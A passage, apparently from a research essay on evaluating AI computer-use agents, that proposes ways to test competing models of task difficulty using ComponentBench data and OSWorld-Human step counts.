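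If one set of weights predicts results in all three spaces, the task view is right about more than the evidence so far suggests. If the predictions work only with separate weights for each space, the refitting view is right. If counting steps predicts results just as well, evaluators don't need to measure buttons.

Researchers could try part of this without running new agents, by fitting the weights to ComponentBench's data on some kinds of control and testing them on others. For whole tasks, they could use the step counts from OSWorld-Human, but they would also need agents' results on each OSWorld task. Those results were missing in 2025, and METR listed them among the first data it wanted for checking whether longer tasks are harder.
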